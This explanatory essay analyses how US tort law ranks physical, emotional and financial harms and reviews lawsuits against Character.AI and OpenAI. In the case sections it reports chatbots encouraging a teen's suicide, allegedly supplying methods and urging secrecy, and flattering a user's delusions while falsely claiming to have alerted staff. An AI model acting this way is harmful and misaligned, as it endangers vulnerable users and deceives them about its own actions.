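# Legal harm categories and what they push chatbot developers to optimise against

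## How tort law sorts injuries, and what that predicts about developers

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue for compensation when someone else's wrong has injured them. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case, in disputes over railways, cars, faulty goods and libels. Over the last few years, users and bereaved families have brought tort suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, over suicides, a killing and psychological harm that they attribute to conversations with these chatbots.

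Tort law protects people more against some kinds of injury than others. Someone physically injured by another's carelessness can usually sue. Someone who suffers only emotional distress can sue in a few situations, and someone who only loses money can seldom sue for carelessness. A chatbot can contribute to any of these injuries. If developers aim their safety work at the harms they could be sued for, a ranking that courts developed for cases such as collisions and faulty audits will also determine which chatbot harms developers measure and prevent.

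### What a claimant must show

The tort of negligence has four elements. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause that kind of injury. The defendant must have breached that duty by acting carelessly. The breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must be one that the law counts as damage. A claimant suing a chatbot developer would typically have to show that the company designed, tested or released its model without reasonable care and that this led to the injury.

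Most of what follows depends on duty. A judge decides, usually early in the case, whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. If not, the claimant never gets to tell a jury how careless the defendant was. The English judge Lord Esher said in 1893 that a man may be as negligent as he pleases towards people to whom he owes no duty. Judges also consider policy when deciding duty. In *Dillon v. Legg*, the California Supreme Court adopted the view that "duty" is only a label for the policy reasons that lead courts to protect a particular claimant (Tobriner, 1968). California decisions matter here because claimants have filed many of the suits against OpenAI in that state's courts.

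Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, such as a hairline crack in a bottle. A design defect is in the blueprint itself, so every unit has it. A failure to warn leaves users unaware of a risk that is not obvious. The maker is liable for manufacturing defects even if it took all reasonable care. For design defects, most courts have the jury weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, and some also require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. These tests make design claims fairly similar to negligence claims.

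Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Classifying chatbots as products would do little to make tort law treat injuries more equally, because courts have rarely let consumers bring product claims for emotional harm. In a 2011 New Jersey case that Ramakrishnan cites, vegetarians sued a restaurant over the distress of having eaten meat in its food, and lost in both negligence and product liability.

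### Three tiers of protection

Tort law protects most broadly against physical injury. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause others by failing to take ordinary care. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, the state's Supreme Court explained that when people or property are physically harmed, it presumes a duty of care and then asks whether anything justifies an exception (Cuéllar, 2019). The leading case on those exceptions concerned a faulty faucet that badly injured a guest's hand.

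The tier depends on the injury, not on how it happened. Tobriner quoted with approval a treatise that would allow recovery where a defendant should have foreseen a fright severe enough to cause bodily illness, even with no risk of impact. Likewise, a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is a death, even though the two exchanged only words. The claimant must still prove that the words caused the death, which can be hard, but the injury belongs in the best-protected class.

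Courts have treated emotional distress differently from physical injury. At first they compensated it only when the claimant also had a physical injury to sue over. Later they also allowed claims from people in the "zone of danger", those whom the defendant's carelessness nearly hit and who fell ill from the fright. California's Supreme Court kept that limit in 1963. The following year, near Sacramento, a driver struck and killed a young girl, Erin Dillon, as she crossed the road in view of her mother and sister. The trial judge dismissed the mother's claim because she had stood outside the zone of danger, but let the sister's proceed because she had stood a few yards closer and might have been inside it. Justice Tobriner wrote of the rule's "hopeless artificiality" and let the mother sue. He told lower courts to consider whether the claimant was near the accident, saw it directly and was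 a close relative of the victim.

Liability widened over the next two decades. In 1980 the same court allowed a claim by a husband whose wife's doctors had wrongly diagnosed her with syphilis and told her to have him tested. *Thing v. La Chusa* (Eagleson, 1989) then narrowed liability by turning the *Dillon* guidelines into requirements: the claimant must be closely related to the victim, must be present and aware of the injury as it happens, and must suffer more than an unconnected witness would. Maria Thing recovered nothing because she had neither seen nor heard the car hit her son. A daughter told her, and she ran to the road and found him bloody, unconscious and, she believed, dead.

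Claimants can recover for distress in two other ways. Certain special relationships carry a duty to avoid causing distress, and the textbook example is an undertaker's relationship with the family of the dead. A person who inflicts severe distress intentionally or recklessly, through outrageous conduct, also commits a separate tort, which California recognised in 1952. A claimant who can prove only that a developer was careless cannot use this tort. Ramakrishnan applies these rules to a model that talks to a child in a highly sexualised way and leaves the child severely distressed. The child was in no physical danger, watched no relative die and had no relationship with the developer of the kind courts recognise. Under settled negligence doctrine, the developer is not liable, however careless it was. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes" and proposes that courts extend the duty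 of care to close them.

Tort law gives the least protection to pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property. Lost wages after a broken leg do not count, because they follow from a bodily injury. The standard American case began in August 1917, when a dry dock company carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller. The firm that had chartered the ship lost two weeks' use of it and sued the company. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), Justice Holmes rejected the claim for the US Supreme Court. The propeller belonged to the ship's owners, the charterers' loss arose only through their contract with those owners, and "the law does not spread its protection so far." Four years later, in *Ultramares v. Touche*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court denied recovery in negligence to a lender that had extended credit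 in reliance on a careless audit of the borrower. The lender had no contract or special relationship with the auditors.

Courts still apply the rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss. In October 2015 a gas storage facility outside Los Angeles began a leak that lasted four months. Some 15,000 people moved out of the surrounding area, and many local firms, including a day care and a martial arts school, lost their customers. None of the businesses that sued claimed injury to a person or to property, and the California Supreme Court held unanimously that the gas company had no tort duty to guard against their losses. New Jersey's highest court has ruled the other way in a comparable case, but other states have mostly declined to follow it.

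The exceptions all involve some dealing between the parties or a transaction meant to benefit the claimant. A person can sue on a contract or for fraud, a client can sue an auditor who invited the client's reliance, and an intended heir can sue a notary who botched the will. Contract law may offer chatbot users little. *Restraining ChatGPT*, a 2023 law-and-economics article by Sarel, points out that OpenAI's terms of use in June of that year disclaimed liability and had users cover OpenAI for claims by third parties. A fraud claim is no easier, because it requires a deceiver with the necessary state of mind. Ramakrishnan argues that if a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer on its own initiative, existing doctrine puts its developer in the same position as the auditors in *Ultramares*.

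### Why courts drew the lines there

One of the two main reasons courts have given for these limits is the fear of trivial or invented claims. Proof of distress depends largely on the claimant's word, unlike a broken arm, which shows on an X-ray, and judges doubted that juries could tell real suffering from faked. Tobriner thought this a poor reason because courts sort honest from dishonest claims every day, and the chance that some frauds succeed does not justify turning away a whole class of people with genuine injuries. The requirement in *Thing* of distress beyond that of an ordinary witness is a milder response to the same worry, since it screens out slight upsets without barring every claim.

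The other reason, the risk of unlimited liability, has lasted better. Physical harm is usually limited, since a car can hit only so many people. Distress and lost money spread to relatives, friends, suppliers and the suppliers' employees. Tobriner had hoped that foreseeability would mark the boundary, but Eagleson concluded after twenty years' experience that it sets "virtually no limit on liability for nonphysical harm". Without another limit, liability could grow out of all proportion to the fault, and nobody could insure against it at a tolerable price. In the gas-leak case the claimants proposed a boundary five miles from the leak, and Cuéllar asked why a shop 4.9 miles away should recover and one at 5.1 miles should not. He also drew on earlier decisions which reasoned that a business can estimate and insure its own possible losses much more easily than a gas company can insure against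 everybody's.

The ranking follows from what courts can verify and contain, not from how severe the injuries are. Eagleson conceded that the rule would deny recovery to some people "whose injury is very real". A developer that used the ranking as a guide to severity would therefore be misreading it.

The second reason may not carry over well to chatbots. Cuéllar expressly left open whether the same line-drawing problems arise "in cyberspace", and cited a Pennsylvania case about a data breach. A developer with account records and conversation logs can identify the people who used its product far more precisely than a gas company can identify everyone who lost business. But drawing the line becomes difficult again when the harm passes from the user to other people, such as clients who rely on the user's mistaken work.

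The judges in the gas-leak litigation also disagreed about incentives. The trial judge had let the businesses' claims go ahead, reasoning that companies which do not face the full cost of accidents "will underinvest in precautions". Cuéllar replied by imagining a company like the "bad man" of Holmes's 1897 essay *The Path of the Law*, who cares only about material consequences to himself. If such a company had to pay for lost trade throughout an evacuation zone, it would want the zone small, and might press officials to shrink it or hide the danger from them. New liability for financial losses could therefore weaken protection for health. The argument shows that a developer's incentives for different harms can interact, though it addresses only one proposed boundary and does not show that every extension of liability backfires.

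### A simple model of the incentive

The trial judge's worry can be put as arithmetic. Sarel, following the economist Steven Shavell, assumes that someone who might cause harm looks at expected damages: the probability of a suit multiplied by the size of the damages. Applied to a developer that is deciding whether to prevent a harm, this gives two quantities:

Developer's saving = number of cases × chance of a successful claim × award

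Society's saving = number of cases × loss in each case

The chance of a successful claim depends on whether the injured person recognises the injury and its source, finds it worthwhile to sue, persuades a judge that a duty exists, and proves breach and causation. Shavell lists reasons why victims don't sue, including losses spread so thinly that no single victim bothers, harms that take years to appear, and doubt about who caused them.

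Here is an invented example. The figures are not estimates of anything. Awards equal losses, and each harm costs $1m to prevent.

| Harm | Cases and loss in each | Society's saving | Chance of a successful claim | Developer's saving | Developer's gain after the $1m cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: death | 1 × $10m | $10m | 30% | $3m | +$2m |
| B: distress | 1,000 × $20,000 | $20m | 0.1% | $20,000 | −$980,000 |
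| C: lost money | 50,000 × $200 | $10m | 0.05% | $5,000 | −$995,000 |

All three harms are worth preventing, since each does at least $10m of damage and costs $1m to stop, but only preventing A saves the developer more than it costs. If only one could be prevented, society would do best to choose B, which does twice the damage of either alternative. The developer would do best to choose A, because preventing it saves the developer 150 times as much as preventing B. For the developer to break even on preventing the other two, the chance of a successful claim would have to rise to 5% for B and 10% for C, which are 50 and 200 times the assumed figures.

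The low chances for B and C come only partly from the rules on duty. Hardly anyone sues over $200, even when the law allows it. A class action, in which one suit covers many people, can solve this problem, and the businesses near the gas leak tried to bring one. They were organised and their losses were large enough, but they lost because they were owed no duty. For a harm like C, a new duty would change little unless people could also join their claims. The duty rule probably matters more for a harm like B, where each person loses $20,000.

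The model leaves out several other influences on developers. A developer with a reputation to protect may lose customers over distress that no court would compensate. Regulators can demand precautions without waiting for a suit, and Sarel notes that harms which escape suit are the usual economic argument for regulation. Insurers, whose policies define injury in their own terms, may refuse cover or attach conditions to it. Some of the people who build these systems would work to prevent B out of conscience, even if it saved the company nothing. The model also assumes that a harm costs the developer the same amount however careful it has been. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing even when harm occurs, so documenting its care may be cheaper than preventing every case.

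### Three predictions

If the legal ranking does steer developers, the record should show certain patterns.

Tort law's ranking of injuries predicts that developers will test for suicide, self-harm and violence earlier and in more detail than for distress, dependence or financial loss. Finding this pattern would be only weak evidence that liability drives testing, because anyone with ordinary moral priorities would also begin with deaths. Harms like harm B, which are non-physical, large in total and hard to sue over, provide a better test. If developers measure such harms early and act on them when no legal claim is likely, that would count against the liability explanation. But liability could also reduce testing, because test results can become evidence in court, and Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating risks that they poorly understand.

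Claimants can be expected to present other harms as physical ones. A lawyer whose client has suffered a breakdown has good reason to plead illness, hospital treatment or bodily symptoms rather than anguish. The old cases hint at this habit. Margery Dillon alleged "injury to her nervous system" as well as emotional shock, and the court expressly confined its ruling to shock that results in physical injury. Maria Thing's complaint used nearly the same words. In suits against chatbot developers, the prediction fails if claimants with purely emotional or financial losses plead them as such and do as well as those who plead physical injury.

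The prediction is that developers will pay attention to a non-physical harm if the law lets people sue for that harm alone. For example, a person whose reputation suffers from a false statement can sue for defamation without any physical injury, so we would expect developers to take more care over false accusations against named people than over false statements that merely cost someone money. Legislatures can also create such claims. *Southern California Gas Company v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County*, an account of the gas-leak case by the legal advocacy group Public Justice, quotes the court's remark that the legislature might improve the economic-loss rule in ways that would be very hard for judges. The prediction would gain support if developers' attention followed soon after a new statute or a successful type of suit, but attention that came well before either would count against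 it.

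## Suicide after chatbot conversations: the Garcia and Raine cases

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, about eight months after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Because both families sued over a death, neither had to persuade a court to compensate distress or lost money alone. They still had to show that the companies owed the boys a duty of care, and to answer the companies' arguments that a chatbot is not a product, that its output is protected speech and that something else caused the death.

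### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets users talk to "Characters", which imitate fictional people, celebrities and professionals. *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises Garcia's allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. He withdrew from his family, quit the basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. He found it five days later and asked the character what she would say if he came home to her right then. The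 reply was "please do my sweet king", and he took his own life moments later.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Both founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and they returned there in 2024. Her claims included wrongful death, product liability, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and breach of Florida's deceptive trade practices statute. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let all of them proceed except the emotional distress claim (785 F. Supp. 3d 1157). Neither side had yet presented evidence, so she decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would support each claim.

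Conway treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia objected to its design, but not so far as Garcia objected to the ideas its characters expressed. The design complaints included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to block indecent content. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas, images and words as products, and Conway cited a decision that a video game was not a product even though it had allegedly inspired a stabbing. She also relied on a Florida case against the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit the claimant. The judge in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how the app worked and not anything it expressed.

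On this reasoning, a claimant can more easily sue a developer for leaving out an age check than for a sentence its model produced. That could lead developers to focus safety work on features that a lawyer can point to, rather than on what the model says to someone in trouble. Conway answered that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

The defendants also argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care. Florida law does not usually hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide, except those who take custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of her son, but argued that their control over the app was enough. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for this, but found a duty under a more general Florida rule. Anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of harming others,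 and who can control that risk, must take care to reduce it. Conway held that this rule applied to the release of Character.AI to the public.

The dismissal of the emotional distress claim shows how much depended on Sewell's death. The District Court gave two reasons. First, conduct outrageous enough for this tort typically involves offensive physical contact, and Sewell dealt with the characters only through his phone or other devices. Second, even if the conduct was outrageous, the defendants had directed it at Sewell and not at his mother, who was not present and did not know about it. This second reason resembles the rule in *Thing v. La Chusa* that a relative must witness the injury. The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, asked why Conway separated the mother from the son when Garcia was also suing for his estate. But the first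 reason would apply to Sewell too. Had he survived with severe distress and no physical injury, he would probably have lost this claim as well, although the word "typically" leaves later judges some room to decide otherwise.

The financial claims did better than tort law's usual ranking of harms would suggest. Sewell had paid $9.99 a month for the premium version, and Conway let Garcia argue that the defendants had unjustly profited from his fees and data. Garcia could also sue under the trade-practices statute, on the basis that characters insisted they were real people and Sewell believed them. Both claims arise from dealings between the user and the company, like most of the exceptions that let people recover for purely financial loss. They were useful additions to a suit over a death, but few people would sue in federal court over the subscription fees alone.

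Conway's ruling on Google lends some support to Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from researching risks. Google employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, the chatbot model on which Garcia says Character Technologies built its own, and had warned that users might read too much meaning into its text. Conway held that this research could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product, so the research helped keep Google in the case. Goldman points out that evidence of later fixes might have defeated the inference.

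The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no appeal court reviewed these rulings. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but do not have to.

### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment. It compared Garcia's suit with earlier suits that courts had dismissed, which blamed music, films, television and video games for harm (passage reproduced in George Mason University, 2026). The company invoked its users' right to receive speech, not its own right to speak. Conway let it assert that right for them, much as the US Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge a law that stopped young men from buying beer.

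However, Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company had likened its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, but had not explained how they were alike in the ways that matter. Courts protect video games as speech because the games communicate ideas, and Conway doubted whether text from a language model does the same. She drew on a concurring opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform hands its content decisions to an AI tool.

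Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong. He argues that stringing words together is speech, and that the open question is whose speech it is. He adds that Barrett's concurrence is not law, and that Conway did not discuss an Illinois decision that rejected similar addiction claims about the game platform Roblox on free-speech grounds. He also rejects the line between design and ideas, arguing that a developer's design choices are part of its expression and that nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what the app does. The free-speech group FIRE asked Conway to allow an immediate appeal so that higher courts could settle the matter without waiting for a trial. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that the group regards AI output as expression that people create with a tool.

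The family's lawyers reply, in Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, that chatbot output does not reflect the human intent that speech requires. They present this as Conway's conclusion, but she left open whether the output is speech. She also agreed with the company that the test of intent Garcia proposed belongs to cases about expressive conduct, such as flag burning.

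The reply to the free-speech defence works best for claims about features. An age check or an alert to parents affects who uses an app and who knows about it, without dictating what a character may say. The reply is weaker when the claim concerns the chatbot's words, and both families rely heavily on those words to prove causation. If higher courts accept the free-speech defence, some claims over deaths will lose the protection that tort law normally gives to physical injury, however careless the developer was, and developers will have less reason to fear such suits.

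### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and, over the following months, told it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to help write a suicide note. He died on 11 April 2025.

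The Raines make seven claims. Four are for design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. The other three are a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, a wrongful death claim and a survival action, which lets the estate pursue claims that the dead person could have brought. The Raines do not make a separate claim for emotional distress, the only kind of claim that Garcia lost. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

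Much of the Raines' case concerns what OpenAI could have known. Its moderation system scores messages for categories such as self-harm, and the Raines allege that it flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations. It was more than 50% confident about 181 of them and more than 90% confident about 23. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April. Yet the system gave a self-harm score of zero to the last photograph he uploaded, which the family considers an obvious warning. The flags were automated, and the figures alone do not show that any employee saw one. But measuring a harm can produce evidence for claimants. If OpenAI had not scored messages, the Raines would have had no such figures, although they could have accused it of failing to check for self-harm.

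The family contrasts this with ChatGPT's handling of copyright. ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of *Empire of AI* because the book is still under copyright. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI could have stopped conversations about suicide in the same way and chose not to. The contrast fits the prediction that developers attend to a non-physical harm when the law lets people sue for that harm alone. Copyright owners suffer no bodily injury, but they can sue for infringement and were already suing OpenAI. The Raines' lawyers drew on a June 2025 hearing in that litigation. But they chose the comparison to help their case. Recognising a request for a whole book is much easier than judging months of conversation, and cutting off a suicidal user may itself do harm.

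According to the Raines, OpenAI once required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching its GPT-4o model, the company replaced this rule with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or leave the conversation. On 12 February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead asked for extra care in risky situations. The Raines attribute both changes to a wish to keep users engaged. But they also allege in the same complaint that the rules for GPT-4o required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources, which complicates their account. If the dates are right, the threat of liability did not stop OpenAI from loosening a rule about the kind of injury the law protects against most strongly, nearly four months after Garcia had sued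 another chatbot company over a death.

### OpenAI's defences and the sharing of fault

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also pointed out that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and the family's complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT much the same thing. This history gives a jury a competing explanation for his death, but it does not settle causation, because a chatbot can make a vulnerable person's death more likely.

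OpenAI also blamed Adam's use of the product, arguing that his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" had caused the harm "in whole or in part", as quoted by the technology news site TechSpot. Under OpenAI's terms, users could not ask about suicide or self-harm and should not rely on the output as a sole source of truth. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI will probably struggle to show that it could not foresee such conversations, because it wrote rules for them and scored messages for self-harm.

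OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and said in December that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. Anyone who has read only the complaint has therefore seen only the excerpts that the family's side chose.

The phrase "in part" matters because a jury can divide fault, and California reduces an award by the harmed person's share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) examined how people divide fault when generative AI is involved. The researchers recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four scenarios, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim,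 the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the researchers' checks in both scenarios, 69 blamed the AI system at least once. In 71 of the 97 allocations that blamed it, some of its share later moved to the victim or the user instead of all going to the company. Part of this is arithmetic, because removing one party's share makes everyone else's larger. After allowing for that, the victim or user still received extra blame in 26 of the 95 allocations where the researchers could calculate this.

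These results apply only indirectly to the Raine case, because none of the scenarios involved suicide, and the victim and the user were different people, whereas Adam was both. They do suggest that jurors who see ChatGPT as an actor in its own right may not hold OpenAI responsible for everything it does. In the invented example of harm A, a death, juries that put 30% of the fault on the user would cut the developer's saving from $3m to $2.1m. Prevention would cost $1m, so the developer would still have a financial incentive to prevent the harm, but a weaker one.

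The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the ChatGPT product liability cases, which include suits by surviving users. A San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By late July there were about two dozen. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. There were 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

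States have also sued. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI is dated 1 June. Eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October with suits that share long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble those in cases that states had recently settled with Meta.

### What the companies changed, and when

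After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT, and alerts to parents when the company determines that a teenager may be in distress, Claims Journal reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced further changes that September, according to PC Gamer. The company also began working on a way to estimate which users are under 18. Character.AI went further and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Garcia said Character.AI's new teen policy came "too late", according to an NBC News headline listed by Tech Justice Law.

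Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 September 2025, describing a chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". By late November, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children that covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. Garcia's lawyers had already filed a second suit against Character.AI, over two other minors, in December 2024, according to AEI, a Washington think tank.

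| Date | Deaths, suits and official action | Changes by the companies |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies | |
| May 2024 | | OpenAI tells ChatGPT to stay in conversations about self-harm (alleged) |
| August 2024 | | Character.AI's rating for ages 12 and over ends (alleged) |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | |
| December 2024 | Second suit against Character.AI, in Texas | |
| February 2025 | | OpenAI removes suicide and self-harm from its disallowed content (alleged) |
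| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies | |
| May 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue | |
| September to November 2025 | Garcia's Senate testimony; Federal Trade Commission inquiry | OpenAI announces parental controls and publishes figures on users in distress; Character.AI restricts under-18s |
| January 2026 | Garcia settlement | |
| June to October 2026 | Nine states sue OpenAI | |

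The dates fit the idea that companies respond when they themselves are sued. On the Raines' account, OpenAI was loosening its rules while Garcia's suit against Character.AI was under way, and it announced parental controls soon after the Raines sued it. But the Raines' complaint also drew press coverage. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* repeated the family's count that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam. OpenAI could therefore have acted to protect its reputation, because it feared Congress or the regulator, or because its staff were appalled by what they read. It may also have begun work on some of these features before the Raines sued.

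Character.AI's rating for ages 12 and over ended after Garcia's son died but about two months before she sued. This doesn't easily fit a simple account in which lawsuits cause changes. The company may have acted because it expected a claim, or for other reasons.

The content of the changes is more informative than their timing. Parental controls, age estimation and limits on under-18s all protect minors, but tort law treats an adult's death as physical injury just as it does a child's, and Swift reports that the coordinated suits concern both. If the companies were responding only to the fear of paying for deaths, they should have made comparable efforts for adults. OpenAI does say it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people in general towards real-world support, but the most visible changes follow the concerns of parents, senators and the Federal Trade Commission. Those changes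 also address the missing age checks in Conway's list of design complaints, so liability may still have influenced their form. Separating the two influences would require a harm that attracted as much publicity as these deaths but gave nobody a realistic legal claim.

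## Delusions without a death: the Brooks case and the coordinated ChatGPT suits

Delusions come close to being that kind of harm. The *Wall Street Journal* covered one man's case in July 2025, and a user who recovers without physical injury has little to sue over under the usual rules. Several such users have sued OpenAI anyway, including Allan Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario. His case is among the hardest to win because he alleges no hospital stay, self-harm or bodily injury.

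### Allan Brooks's three weeks

Brooks's account appears in Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc*, an amended complaint dated 6 November 2025. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes, and had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi. The conversation drifted to a theory that numbers can change over time, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics" and praised as revolutionary. It later told him the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private communications.

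Over 21 days, Brooks spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT, about 14 hours a day. He forgot to eat and withdrew from his family. With ChatGPT's help, he sent written warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies. He says he asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." When he said his brother suspected mania, it told him that he was not manic and that most people were not ready for what he had found.

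Brooks finally described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at "approaching 0%". That answer helps him argue that OpenAI could have built a safer product. But Gemini was responding to a summary, without the weeks of conversation ChatGPT had with him, so the comparison is not quite fair.

Brooks's lawyers blame sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are right. OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic", and said it had reversed the change. Brooks's trouble began in May, so either the problem went beyond that update or the reversal did not fully work. Steven Adler, an independent investigator, later ran one of Brooks's conversations through OpenAI's own safety classifiers. They flagged 83% of ChatGPT's 200 or more messages for over-validating Brooks and 86% for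 unwavering agreement. Adler noted that the rates varied between conversations.

The lawyers also quote ChatGPT's apologies to Brooks as if they were admissions, but these are poor evidence, because a chatbot that agrees with him that he has broken encryption will probably also agree that it has harmed him. ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI's staff for review, which it had no means of doing. An email from an OpenAI support agent is better evidence. The agent wrote that Brooks's experience went beyond typical errors and highlighted "a critical failure in the safeguards".

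### When California compensates distress

*Dillon* and *Thing* concerned bystanders, people distressed by an injury to someone else. Brooks complains about what ChatGPT did to him, so in California he would have to qualify as a "direct victim". The California Supreme Court developed this category in *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals*, the 1980 case about the wrong syphilis diagnosis. It also held that a claimant with serious distress need not show physical injury. For some years *Molien* seemed to mean that anyone could sue over serious distress that the defendant should have foreseen.

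The court later ruled that out. In *Marlene F. v. Affiliated Psychiatric Medical Clinic* (1989) and *Burgess v. Superior Court* (1992), it explained that a direct victim must identify a duty that the defendant took on, that the law imposes, or that arises from their relationship. Marlene F. could sue over a therapist's molestation of her son because the therapist was treating her too. Burgess could sue her obstetrician for the distress she suffered because her baby was injured during delivery, since she was the doctor's patient.

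*Potter v. Firestone* (1993) was brought by people living near a landfill who feared cancer after toxic waste got into their well water. The court held that California has no general duty to avoid negligently causing distress. Unless the defendant took on a duty concerned with the claimant's emotional condition, the claimant must show that the distress resulted from the breach of some other duty. With rare exceptions, that breach must also have threatened physical injury.

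A surviving chatbot user must therefore show either a special relationship with the developer or a threat of bodily harm. Brooks's lawyers come close to alleging such a relationship when they accuse OpenAI of practising psychotherapy without a licence, but they do so in his consumer-law claim, not to establish a duty of care. The argument would suit him badly anyway, since he came to ChatGPT to talk about number theory. Someone who used ChatGPT as a therapist, as Sam Altman has acknowledged many people do, could argue it more strongly. Missed meals are also weak evidence that ChatGPT put Brooks in physical danger.

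### Brooks's five claims

Brooks brings two claims in strict product liability, two in negligence and one under California's Unfair Competition Law.

Brooks's strict liability claim for defective design rests on what ordinary consumers expect. His lawyers argue that they would not expect a chatbot to win their trust and then encourage them through a mental health crisis. Brooks must first persuade a judge that ChatGPT is a product, as Garcia did for parts of Character.AI. He then faces a problem that Garcia did not, because strict liability is mainly a remedy for physical harm to people and property. His lawyers reuse the Raines' point that ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted books, but it is weaker here. To stop conversations about delusions, OpenAI would have to distinguish a delusion from an unusual idea worth pursuing, and the two would have looked much alike early in Brooks's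 conversations.

The strict liability claim for failure to warn has the same problem with the type of injury, and it also has a problem with causation. Brooks says a warning would have made him sceptical, but he was already sceptical enough to ask for reassurance more than 50 times, and his brother's alarm did not stop him. His lawyers could reply that he had come to trust ChatGPT over his brother, so a warning from ChatGPT might have worked.

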